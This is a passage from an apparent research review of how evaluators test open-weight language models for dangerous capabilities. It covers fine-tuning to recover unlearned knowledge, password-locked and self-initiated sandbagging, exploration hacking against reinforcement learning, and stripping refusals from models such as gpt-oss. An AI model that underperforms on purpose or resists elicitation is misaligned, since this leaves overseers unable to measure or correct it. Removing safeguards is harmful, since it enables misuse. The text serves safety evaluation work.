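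A cautious estimate can be far from accurate. For representation rerouting, fine-tuning reached 0.66, while the best prompt reached only 0.28. Gentler attacks, such as pruning and fine-tuning on encyclopedia text, better predicted which models would be more vulnerable to prompts. Their success correlated with that of the prompt-based attacks, though more weakly for the private attack. When the researchers used four attack results to predict the success of the worst prompt-based attack, including tampering results raised the correlation between predicted and actual success from 0.77 to 0.83. This improvement is modest, but tampering also took less computation than the leading prompt-based attacks.

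Che and colleagues repeated the experiment on nine models trained to refuse or comply with harmful requests. Fine-tuning again tended to beat prompting, but nine models were too few to show whether the two kinds of attack were reliably correlated.

### Revealing a capability or teaching it

A higher score after fine-tuning doesn't prove that the model already had the ability, because the training could have taught it. This distinction matters when a developer claims to have removed some knowledge or an evaluator suspects sandbagging. It matters less for judging what an attacker could do with an open-weight model, since the danger is similar in either case and the main concern is how much the fine-tuning costs.

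Che and colleagues' strongest attacks trained the unlearned models on biology papers, which may have contained some of the facts in the test. Still, 16 steps is very little training to learn a subject, and O'Brien and colleagues' models, trained without most of the hazardous material, resisted far longer training on biology text. The unlearned models therefore probably still contained most of what they seemed to have lost, although the two studies used different models and tests.

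In principle, the best control is to train a second model from scratch without the data that the first was made to unlearn, then give both models the same fine-tuning. If only the first model improves quickly, it must have kept the knowledge. But *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that such retraining is too expensive for modern language models.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a control that needs fewer resources. They collected facts that a model can't infer from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and tried to make the model unlearn all of them. They then fine-tuned the model on about four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. If the model can answer the test questions, the answers must still be in its weights, because it couldn't have worked them out from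 the fine-tuning facts.

They measured the result as

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after fine-tuning / accuracy of the original model after fine-tuning

Both models receive the same fine-tuning, so a general benefit such as practice with the question format shouldn't favour the unlearned one. If the unlearned model scored 60% and the original 65%, the recovery rate would be 92%. Unlike the recovery formula used for locked models, this measure doesn't subtract the starting score. A model that had forgotten everything could still score 25% by guessing on four-option questions, which would give a recovery rate of 38% in this example.

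Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B, using historical dates, MMLU questions and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed. The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method that largely preserved the model's other abilities. That is far above what guessing could produce, so it is strong evidence that the methods had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

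They also fine-tuned the model on randomly generated birthdays, then tried to make it unlearn them. Their results suggest that facts learned this way may be easier to remove than facts from pretraining, so a test that first teaches a model invented facts could make an unlearning method look better than it is.

*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) applies a similar control by retraining models on data that gives no direct information about the test questions. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) argues that many tests can't support their usual conclusion that unlearning has failed, and that evaluators should give the model as little new information as possible through prompts or fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger's method gives the model plenty of new information but keeps it separate from the answers. That method is only as reliable as the assumption that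 the facts are independent, which is easier to defend for random birthdays than for questions about biology.

An evaluator who suspects sandbagging can also fine-tune a model known to be honest in the same way. If both models improve by 10 points, the gain is weak evidence that the suspected model was hiding an ability. Taylor and colleagues' blue team made this comparison with a trusted 8-billion-parameter model, but benign models varied in how much they gained, so one comparison model was not enough.

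### Planted locks and natural sandbagging

Niyigaba and colleagues distinguish between developer-induced sandbagging, in which people deliberately make a model underperform, and model-initiated sandbagging, which arises from what the model has learned. They cite experiments in which models strategically underperformed without being told to. Most elicitation methods have been tested mainly on the developer-induced kind.

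Greenblatt and colleagues identify several reasons their password-locked models might be unrealistically easy to unlock. A password-locked model can follow a simple rule, whereas natural sandbagging might depend on the context in more complicated ways. The researchers also trained the model to do the task well when it saw the password, which may have made the hidden ability easier to recover. And they trained it to imitate real attempts at the task, so there were some successes for reinforcement learning to reinforce.

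They tested one of these concerns by training models from the start with locks built in, using a simple task with sequences of numbers. Fine-tuning still unlocked these models, but it took two to four times as many demonstrations as it did for models locked later through fine-tuning. This suggests that locks built in from the start are harder to remove but not fundamentally different, though the models had only 18 million parameters.

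To get closer to natural sandbagging, Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward models for answering incorrectly whenever the prompt suggested an evaluation, with no fixed password. Reference-grafting recovered 95% to 101% of the hidden performance in three model families when the answer was a single letter. When one model wrote its answers freely, the method failed in three of four runs. Each way of inducing sandbagging produced a different direction in the activations, so success against a password lock is weak evidence that the same edit would work on a model that had learned to sandbag by itself.

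A model that sandbagged deliberately might be easier to catch than a locked one because, as Taylor and colleagues point out, it might reveal its plan while reasoning. Their locked models could underperform without doing so. But a deliberate sandbagger might also be harder to catch, if it performed well whenever it recognised that it was being trained and underperformed the rest of the time. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) showed that models trained to underperform selectively could resist reinforcement learning meant to bring out their abilities in biosecurity and AI research.

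Failures on planted locks are therefore more informative about natural sandbagging than successes. A method that can't open a simple lock probably won't work on a model that actively resists, but even one that opens every planted lock may still fail on such a model.

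## Tests before release and altered copies afterwards

Before releasing an open-weight model, its developer can fine-tune it as an attacker might and test the result. This practice, called worst-case fine-tuning, estimates how harmful other people could make the model. Few developers have published such a test. Anyone can already download thousands of models whose safeguards other people have removed.

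### The attacker OpenAI assumed

OpenAI published the most detailed test of this kind in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss. Other developers had reported how often their released models refused harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI considered this inadequate because a determined attacker can alter the model first. They therefore tried to make gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

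They assumed an attacker who understands machine learning, can run large-scale reinforcement learning, can collect specialised data and has a seven-figure dollar budget for GPU time. This attacker could not train a comparable model from scratch, but would be much more powerful than the ones in most earlier experiments. Lermen and colleagues, for example, spent less than $200 removing the refusals of a 70-billion-parameter model.

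To stop the model from refusing, the researchers used reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to almost 0%, and the model kept its ability on general tests. The researchers also tried to make the model better at dangerous tasks, using further reinforcement learning on biology or cybersecurity problems and letting the model use tools such as a web browser.

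All of this ran on the system OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models, which someone with a single GPU and a LoRA adapter could not easily copy. The results are therefore more useful as an estimate of the upper limit on what an attacker could achieve, and they don't show what a cheap attack would achieve. If a model stays below a danger threshold after this much training, that is better evidence of safety than a failed attempt with a small adapter.

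The threshold comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. A model has "High" capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. The framework also covers AI self-improvement, but Wallace and colleagues left this out of their study because they thought that gpt-oss was far from the self-improvement threshold and that fine-tuning would make little difference.

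### Biology results

OpenAI used four main biology tests. The last column of the table compares the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below High.

| Test | Task | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | Find mistakes in laboratory procedures | 54% (80th percentile of experts) | Lower |
| TroubleshootingBench | Work out what went wrong in an experiment | 80th percentile of 12 experts | Lower |
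| Tacit knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 80% (experts' most common answers) | One point higher |
| Free response | Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% | Lower |

On the free-response test, the released gpt-oss scored 0.0 because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the expert baseline. An evaluator who tested only the released model would have found no dangerous ability on this test, although an attacker could bring out a good deal by fine-tuning the model.

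Passing the baseline does not mean the model could guide someone through making a weapon. The baseline is approximate, and another language model marked the answers against detailed criteria, a method that may favour long, thorough answers. The other three tests use mostly harmless questions as stand-ins for dangerous ones, so refusals hardly affected them. On the two tests about laboratory procedures, the fine-tuned model stayed below the expert baseline, even though part of its training had targeted that skill. Experts wrote the TroubleshootingBench questions from procedures they had used that are not available online, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the answers.

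Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing the model's refusals and letting it use a web browser. They tried asking several copies of the model the same question and taking the most common answer, but this did not raise the scores further.

OpenAI used a helpful-only version of o3, so that refusals would not lower its scores. It also ran four additional tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss and o3 performed about equally well on these tests. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was about 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

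The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, though often by a small margin. In OpenAI's own tests, it was about level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 on ProtocolQA. On the free-response test, it was statistically indistinguishable from these two models and Qwen3 Thinking. It was clearly ahead of all three on TroubleshootingBench, but so was the original gpt-oss. The researchers concluded that the marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible, was small. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

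### Cybersecurity results

Most of the cybersecurity tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a deliberately vulnerable program. The researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 challenges and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. They also used five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes many steps.

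Fine-tuning made little difference on the cybersecurity tests. The score on professional challenges rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error, and it stayed below o3's. On the cyber ranges, every model scored 0% unless the researchers gave it hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove. Web browsing didn't help much either, because the fine-tuned model didn't try to use the browser 74% of the time and found useful information with it in only 4% of cases. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach too soon.

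An attacker can also make many attempts. If a model had a 1% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to their results and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. Someone searching open-source code for flaws on their own computer might be able to make that many attempts, but the owner of a live system might notice so many failures.

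### Weak points in the comparison

The researchers did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models or give them the same tools. They acknowledge that this underestimates what an attacker could do with those models. For a decision about releasing gpt-oss, however, the error is on the cautious side, because equal treatment would probably have raised the rivals' scores and reduced any lead gpt-oss had.

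Other limitations could have made gpt-oss look safer than it is. The training data was fairly small and covered only some of the relevant skills, and the model had only basic tools. Further pretraining could have restored some of the biology material that OpenAI had filtered out, but the researchers did none. An attacker with better data or more specialised software might get more capability from the model.

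The comparison also depends on whether o3 was below the High threshold. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed OpenAI's methods before the release. It notes that o3 had scored above the expert baseline on three of four biology evaluations, all except ProtocolQA. ProtocolQA was therefore especially important to the claim that o3, and by extension gpt-oss, was below the threshold. METR asked for extra checks on this test. OpenAI corrected an earlier version that had overestimated performance and retested all the models.

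METR also asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it decides through a holistic process, and later said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds", but it did not share them. Outsiders can therefore look at the test results but can't check how OpenAI concluded from them that a model is below High.

METR made 17 recommendations in all, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR counts eight as implemented and a ninth, on the criteria, as partially addressed. Its review was deliberately narrow. OpenAI would consider only changes it could make within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and removed a reference to a confidential draft at OpenAI's request, though it says its conclusions stayed the same.

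The review also excluded one realistic way for gpt-oss to become more dangerous, because OpenAI assumed the attacker would pay for all the training. A biology company could retrain the model extensively for legitimate research and publish the new weights. Someone without the skill or money to make the improved model could then misuse it.

### Inkling's assessment

Nearly a year later, Thinking Machines ran a similar but less transparent test on a much larger model, the 975-billion-parameter Inkling, which it released in July 2026. According to the *Inkling Model Card* (2026), running the model at 16-bit precision takes at least 2 terabytes of GPU memory, and a compressed version needs at least 600 GB. Fine-tuning with LoRA would still require holding the frozen weights in memory, so most individuals could not fine-tune Inkling on their own hardware, though an attacker with a seven-figure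 budget could.

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains how the company assessed Inkling and a smaller model, Inkling-Small. It ran its own safety tests and gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling:

- Scale AI looked for general misuse.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including on suicide and eating disorders.
- FAR.AI tested capabilities related to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
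- Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage.

The company also fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests and ran its dangerous-capability tests on these helpful-only versions. It reports that they gave no new uplift (additional help with harmful tasks) and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. From all the tests, it concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond what those models already posed.

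This conclusion is hard to check because neither document gives the helpful-only models' scores, the cost and method of the fine-tuning, or how large a difference the company would have considered material. The outside testers' findings appear only in the company's summary. Thinking Machines sells a fine-tuning service and favours open weights, so it has an interest in the result.

The model card gives refusal scores for the released version. Inkling scored 98.6% on StrongREJECT, where higher is safer on the card's scale. The nine models in the comparison, open and closed, scored between 98.0% and 99.8%, so the test hardly distinguishes them. Thinking Machines states that refusals are not a durable safeguard in an open-weight model. Others can remove this safeguard, and the company published no figures for what the model can do afterwards.

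Thinking Machines also seems to have fine-tuned its models more narrowly than OpenAI did. It describes the study as eliciting worst-case capabilities, but the only training it mentions was to make the models comply, not to make them better at dangerous tasks. This may matter less than it seems in biology, where most of gpt-oss's improvement came from removing refusals and adding a browser. Whether the same is true of Inkling depends partly on which tools its helpful-only versions could use, which the company does not describe.

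### Releases without worst-case fine-tuning

Casper and colleagues checked the technical reports for ten model families released between January and October 2025. They took the most popular model from each of the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. The list included Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemma 3. Only the documentation for gpt-oss reported any tests of the model after tampering. Six of the ten reports mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, and none mentioned training the model to resist tampering. Some developers may have run tests without reporting them, but outsiders can't rely on unreported results.

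The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) explains why Meta left out worst-case fine-tuning when it assessed Code World Model (CWM), a 32-billion-parameter model for writing and analysing code. Meta compared CWM with three open-weight models from 2025, including gpt-oss-120b, and found that it generally performed no better on tests related to cyberattacks and to chemical and biological weapons. CWM solved 10 of 40 professional capture-the-flag challenges, while the other models solved between 7 and 11. None of the four fully broke into any of 10 practice machines. Meta concluded that releasing CWM was unlikely to add meaningful risk.

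Meta made some effort to bring out each model's best performance by trying different prompts and allowing 10 attempts at each challenge. But it did not fine-tune any of the models, because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. It says it intends to explore fine-tuning in future evaluations.

That assumption does not rule out fine-tuned models, because a non-expert can download a copy that someone else has altered. Removing refusals could also change how models compare. Meta noticed that the models sometimes described in general terms how to solve a challenge instead of solving it, possibly because of their safety training. It suspected such "soft refusals" in gpt-oss-120b, which solved none of the hard challenges.

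If soft refusals lowered gpt-oss's score, CWM added even less to what was already available, and if they lowered CWM's, Meta underestimated its own model. The two models' totals differed by a single challenge, so a few soft refusals could have reversed their order. Fine-tuning both models not to refuse, then retesting them, would have been the most direct way to measure the effect.

### Government tests of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2

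The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published their results on 23 July 2026, after the model became available but before Moonshot released its weights. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) describe no attempt to remove the model's safeguards, and report that the safeguards did not stop it from trying to carry out cyberattacks in the tests.

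One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 (the strongest open-weight model for cyberattacks in June) reached step 11, and the leading US models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of 10 attempts. The network had no defenders, and its designers had deliberately built in a route for the attacker, so this does not show how well the model would do against a protected company.

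In another test, models had to turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any code they choose, while the strongest models achieved it on an average of 20 flaws.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not block these tasks, so removing the safeguards would probably have changed the results little, as with gpt-oss in cybersecurity. The published assessment does not cover biology, where refusals had hidden much more of gpt-oss's ability. It also does not establish how much the model might improve with additional training on cybersecurity tasks. UK AISI and CAISI call their results preliminary and say that the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run.

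Moonshot has since released the weights under a licence that permits modification, according to the trade publication TechInformed. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits, so even fine-tuning it with LoRA would require a lot of hardware. But a group with enough hardware can alter such a model and share the result with people who couldn't have fine-tuned it themselves.

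CAISI (2026) also assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the US models it was compared with, though it seemed more resistant to jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models. CAISI notes that it tested only prompt-based jailbreaks, and that anyone who runs the model on their own machines can get around its safeguards, however robust they are. The jailbreak results are therefore most useful to companies that offer GLM-5.2 as a hosted service.

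### Safeguards switched off in closed models

Evaluators also weaken safeguards when they test the capabilities of closed models. In the Kimi K3 comparison, UK AISI / CAISI switched off the US models' system-level safeguards to reduce refusals and measure the models' full ability. Safety training could still have caused refusals, an obstacle that a helpful-only version removes.

In biology, Wallace and colleagues used helpful-only o3 as an upper estimate of what an attacker could get from the hosted model by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful request into parts that look harmless. In cybersecurity, they used ordinary o3 because it refused only 0.7% of the time.

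A developer can keep the helpful-only version of a closed model to itself. Outsiders then have to get past the company's filters and monitoring, and will usually achieve less than the helpful-only version did in tests, so its score is a cautious estimate of what they can do. With an open-weight model, an outsider can make a helpful-only version and publish it, so the score is a fairly direct forecast of what people can do with the model.

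### Altered copies on Hugging Face

In July 2026, more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face had tags indicating that their safeguards had been removed, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). When the article appeared in November, Hugging Face had removed one model that its publisher marketed for cyberattacks, but many others remained.

This count isn't limited to models altered with PEFT, because one of the tags refers to editing the weights directly, without any training. Halloran found that this method did less damage to a model's other abilities than jailbreak-tuning. Some entries may also be different versions of the same altered model, and a tagged model may still refuse requests or may no longer work well.

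The count may also be too low, because it leaves out altered models without these tags and copies on other websites. Researchers can look for hidden relationships between models by comparing their weights. Casper and colleagues explain that comparing two models takes little computation, but mapping a platform as large as Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. Current methods also work less well on models made by merging several others. Watermarks, identifying patterns that a developer builds into a model, can become undetectable after fine-tuning, compression or merging.

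The tags refer to missing safeguards, not new skills, so they show that many people have pursued the first of OpenAI's two aims, which also takes fewer resources. They don't show how many people have trained models to be better at dangerous tasks. Casper and colleagues cite research that found open-weight models fine-tuned specifically for malicious purposes, but this doesn't establish how much damage anyone has done with those models.

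A count of available models doesn't show how many people use them, or for what. The clearest evidence of harm that Casper and colleagues cite is that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material. For language models, Stokel-Walker quotes George Kurtz, the head of the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, who called models with their safeguards removed "certainly problematic". Kurtz has a commercial interest in the subject, and his remark is an opinion rather than evidence of a particular attack.

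### Legitimate uses of altered models

People also alter models for useful purposes, some of which require a model to discuss dangerous subjects. In July 2026, AI agents from an OpenAI security test broke into Hugging Face's systems. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, said the company could not use closed models to analyse the attack because of their safety restrictions, according to ETN's Finnish news report *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*. After trying several models, the company switched to an open one that it could adapt to security research and run on its own machines. This shows a clear benefit of open weights. It is weaker evidence that defenders need models with no safeguards, since an ordinary open model may be enough for such work.

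Fine-tuning can also produce tools for defence. Thinking Machines cites the winners of a US government competition, the DARPA AI Cyber Challenge, who fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to make gpt-oss-safeguard, which checks whether content breaks a given policy. These models are also altered copies, although their makers did not intend to help anyone cause harm.

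Safety researchers also rely on altered models. They could not have made the password-locked models or run most of the experiments on removing refusals without access to weights. UK AISI says some of its work on model transparency requires this access.

A website that hosts models can't easily separate these uses from harmful ones, because the same refusal-free model could help a security team study an attack or a criminal prepare one. Inspecting the model's weights wouldn't show which of them had downloaded it.

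## What an evaluation of a released model can show

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can make any altered version that their data, skill and computing power allow. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that no mechanism exists to test these versions before people use them, and that the models people run differ more and more from the one evaluators tested as people alter copies that were already altered. How much a test of the released model proves therefore depends on whether the developer's claim covers only that model or altered versions too.

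### Refusal, incapability and reachability

Let θ be the weights of the tested version, and let R(θ, B) be the set of all models that someone could produce from θ with a budget B of data, skill and computing power. A developer could make three different claims:

- **Refusal:** the tested version refuses harmful requests.
- **Incapability:** the tested version lacks a dangerous capability, whether or not it refuses.
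- **Reachability:** no version in R(θ, B) has that capability.

If c measures capability and T is the level that counts as dangerous, the reachability claim is

c(θ′) < T for every θ′ in R(θ, B)

The set grows with the budget and always includes the tested version, because leaving a model unchanged uses none of the budget. If no reachable version is dangerous, the tested version isn't either, but the tested version can be safe while another reachable version is dangerous. The claim also needs a limit on B, because someone with unlimited resources could ignore θ and train a dangerous model from scratch, which would make the claim false for every release. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that a defence can only make this harder.

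A safeguard evaluation such as StrongREJECT tests the refusal claim. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a formula for how much a perfect result should change an evaluator's mind. Suppose a model gives harmful answers either at an unacceptable rate p₁ or at an acceptable rate p₀. After n independent requests with no harmful answer, the evaluator should multiply the odds of the unacceptable rate by

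((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀))ⁿ

StrongREJECT has 313 requests. If a model fails on none of them, the odds that its failure rate is 1% rather than 0.5% fall to about a fifth of what they were. The same result is much weaker evidence at lower rates. It multiplies the odds that the rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% by only 0.86. An attacker who can repeat a request thousands of times may still find a failure that happens once in a thousand attempts.

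Refusals can't show that a model is incapable, because a model can refuse whether or not it knows how to do the task. To measure capability, evaluators need a test that refusals can't affect, such as a multiple-choice test that reads the model's choice among four letters, or a helpful-only version of the model. To support a claim about what an attacker could reach by fine-tuning the model, they need to run worst-case fine-tuning with several methods, at a budget comparable to the attacker's.

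*FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, keeps knowledge, resistance to attack and the harmfulness of answers separate for similar reasons. Measuring only knowledge overstates the risk from a model that refuses, while a high refusal rate can understate the risk if the few answers the model does give are useful to an attacker. Combining the measures can also hide how dangerous an open-weight model would be without its refusals, which is what matters most for such a model. Dombrowski and colleagues' measure multiplies accuracy by compliance, so a model with 80% accuracy and 30% compliance scores 0.24, the same as a model with 30% accuracy and 80% compliance. Only the first would become much more dangerous without its refusals.

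In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) recommend testing every model both with and without its safeguards. The table shows what they would conclude from each combination of results.

| Dangerous capability without safeguards | Refusals with safeguards | Hosted release | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not found | Strong | Probably safe | Probably safe |
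| Not found | Weak | May be safe | May be safe |
| Found | Strong | May be safe with restrictions | Unsafe |
| Found | Weak | Needs stronger safeguards first | Unsafe |

Bowen and colleagues' reasoning is sound for an attacker who only removes refusals. But the tests without safeguards don't cover models that someone has taught new skills, so a "probably safe" result supports the incapability claim better than the reachability claim. Their "unsafe" label also doesn't depend on whether people can already get the same capability elsewhere.

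### Why a high score transfers better than a low one

If one version of a model has a dangerous capability, the claim that no reachable version has it is false, whatever the results from other versions. The model file remains available to anyone who has downloaded it, even if later fine-tuning damages some copies. A low score for one version does not show what other versions can do. For instance, the released gpt-oss scored 0.0 on a biology test only because it refused to answer.

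According to Zhang (2026) in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites Righetti's seemingly opposite argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is likely to be safe, while one that passes is not necessarily dangerous.

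Krueger and Righetti can both be right, because a test result can mislead in two ways. A test may measure only part of what a harmful task requires, so a model that passes may still fail at the task. Failing the test is more informative if the task is impossible without that part, but only if the model really lacks it and, for an open-weight release, it would be hard to add. A low score doesn't meet these conditions if the model refused to answer, or if someone could teach it the missing material in an afternoon.

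*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) suggests starting with simple prompts or multiple-choice questions, because a model's failure on them may be enough to rule out elevated risk. This approach makes sense for a small model whose scores stay near chance even after fine-tuning. It helps less with leading models, which pass many such tests. According to Zhang, Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that, even after extensive evaluations, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

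The value of a low score also depends on who has the burden of proof. *International Agreements on AI Safety* contrasts Righetti, who assumes that policymakers must show a model is dangerous, with Miotti and Wasil, who want developers to provide affirmative evidence of safety, as companies in other high-risk industries do. If developers had the burden, they would have to explain why refusals or weak elicitation did not cause the low score.

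### How much a low score should change a belief

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability in light of evidence, shows how much elicitation matters. The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous capability, and that a harmless model would score low 99% of the time. If a dangerous model would score low 90% of the time because it refuses, then

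P(dangerous | low score) = (0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.99) = 0.185

The low score reduces the probability that the model is dangerous only slightly, from 20% to about 18.5%. If the evaluator fine-tunes the model to bring out its abilities, so that a dangerous model would score low only 10% of the time, the same low score reduces the probability to about 2.5%. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 such models, 200 of them dangerous and 800 harmless.

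| Test | Dangerous models with a low score | Harmless models with a low score | Chance of danger after a low score | Chance of danger after a high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without fine-tuning | 180 | 792 | 18.5% | 71.4% |
| With fine-tuned elicitation | 20 | 792 | 2.5% | 95.7% |

Even the weak test is informative when the score is high, because harmless models rarely score high on it.

Elicitation helps only if it separates dangerous models from harmless ones. Suppose the fine-tuning teaches the material on the test, so that harmless models now score low only 15% of the time, against 10% for dangerous ones. A low score then reduces the probability that a model is dangerous from 20% to 14.3%, and a high score raises it to 20.9%. Kaur calculates that five independent tests of this quality provide less evidence than a single test that elicits harm from 90% of dangerous models and 10%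 of harmless ones. The number of successful attacks is therefore a poor measure of an evaluation's quality.

This criticism applies to the incapability claim. Under the reachability claim, a model counts as dangerous if someone within the budget could teach it the capability, so an evaluator who succeeds by teaching it has correctly detected the danger. Evaluators should decide which claim they are testing before they choose the fine-tuning data.

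Repeating a weak test may not help much either. Ten independent low scores on the test without fine-tuning would reduce the probability from 20% to about 9%. But if the model scores low because it always refuses that kind of question, the scores are not independent, and ten provide little more evidence than one. Kaur makes a similar point about models that recognise a test and use one strategy throughout it.

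The example also depends on two figures that evaluators rarely know: how often elicitation misses a capability and the starting probability that the model is dangerous. Experiments on models with planted capabilities can roughly estimate the first, but they may underestimate it for a model that has learned to sandbag by itself. If the starting probability were 50%, a low score after fine-tuned elicitation would still leave a 9.2% chance that the model is dangerous, which might be too high for an irreversible release. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* recommends using the latest estimate of a model's risk. Where none exists, an evaluator can start from signs such as the training data or the planned form of release.

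### Attackers with fewer resources than the evaluator

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) divides the people who might use an open-weight model into four groups: ordinary users, who don't modify weights; skilled developers with public LoRA tools; professional teams capable of full fine-tuning; and groups with resources comparable to a model developer's. Ordinary users can download a model that a professional team has altered, so worst-case fine-tuning doesn't necessarily exaggerate the danger, even if most attackers lack a laboratory's skill.

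The objection is more persuasive for attacks that add dangerous skills. Thousands of models with their safeguards removed are already available, while there is much less evidence that people have shared models with greatly improved skills in biology or cyberattacks. An evaluator could therefore assume that anyone can get a copy that doesn't refuse harmful requests, and then consider separately how many people could pay for further training. Tse and colleagues note that because fine-tuning the largest models is expensive, the risk comes mainly from well-resourced attackers.

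An attacker's lack of scientific knowledge is less reassuring, because the model may supply some of that knowledge. Zhang describes a study from March 2026 in which novices with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks as novices with only internet search. The study tested knowledge, so it doesn't show that the participants could have done the laboratory work.

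Refusals can still stop casual users. Someone who asks a dangerous question on impulse may give up after a refusal, and many people will only use the version the developer published. Tse and colleagues make a similar case for publishing filters with a model, arguing that filters help prevent accidental misuse and deter unsophisticated users. A safeguard evaluation is good evidence of how well refusals work on these users, but it is weak evidence for anyone willing to spend a few minutes looking for an altered copy.

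When a model is hosted, the safeguards outside its weights stay in place, so attackers can obtain fewer altered versions of it. Thinking Machines considers hosted fine-tuning riskier than ordinary access to a hosted model but less risky than publishing the weights, because the company can still revoke a customer's access. This is a reason to evaluate the whole service, including what a customer could do through fine-tuning, in addition to testing the model without safeguards. Bowen and colleagues cite research in which attackers got past the checks on fine-tuning services, and they note that thieves or insiders could take the weights.

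A developer can also start with hosted access and publish the weights later. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 in 2026. Selected security partners tested the model first, then Z.ai widened access, and it published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Z.ai helped write Tse and colleagues' framework, so this is a company's favourable account of its own release. But the order makes sense because a company can still decide to withhold the weights until it publishes them.

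Removing refusals sometimes damages a model's other abilities, but an attacker can look for a method that avoids this. An evaluator who tries only one method may mistake the damage for a lack of capability in the released model. Bowen and colleagues' definition of a model without safeguards requires it to do at least about as well as the released model on subjects where neither refuses, and evaluators can use this as a check. If a helpful-only version does clearly worse on ordinary chemistry questions, its low score on dangerous chemistry is weak evidence of what the original can do.

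### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

Releasing an open-weight model with a dangerous capability may add little risk if people can already get that capability elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a broad consensus that openness should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds compared with alternatives such as closed models or other technologies.

Thinking Machines relied on this argument when it released Inkling. It reasoned that people could already download models at least as strong in the dangerous areas, and that defenders already had to deal with them. A developer that held back a model like Inkling would give up the benefits of openness and might prevent very little harm.

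The argument depends on a fair comparison, and test scores alone may not provide one. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that scores leave out some differences between models, such as how easy a model is to run or how often it makes up facts. Thinking Machines considered whether Inkling would make harmful capabilities easier to use because it can handle images and sound or because it is easy to customise. A model with the same biology score as its rivals could still add risk if it ran on a much cheaper computer.

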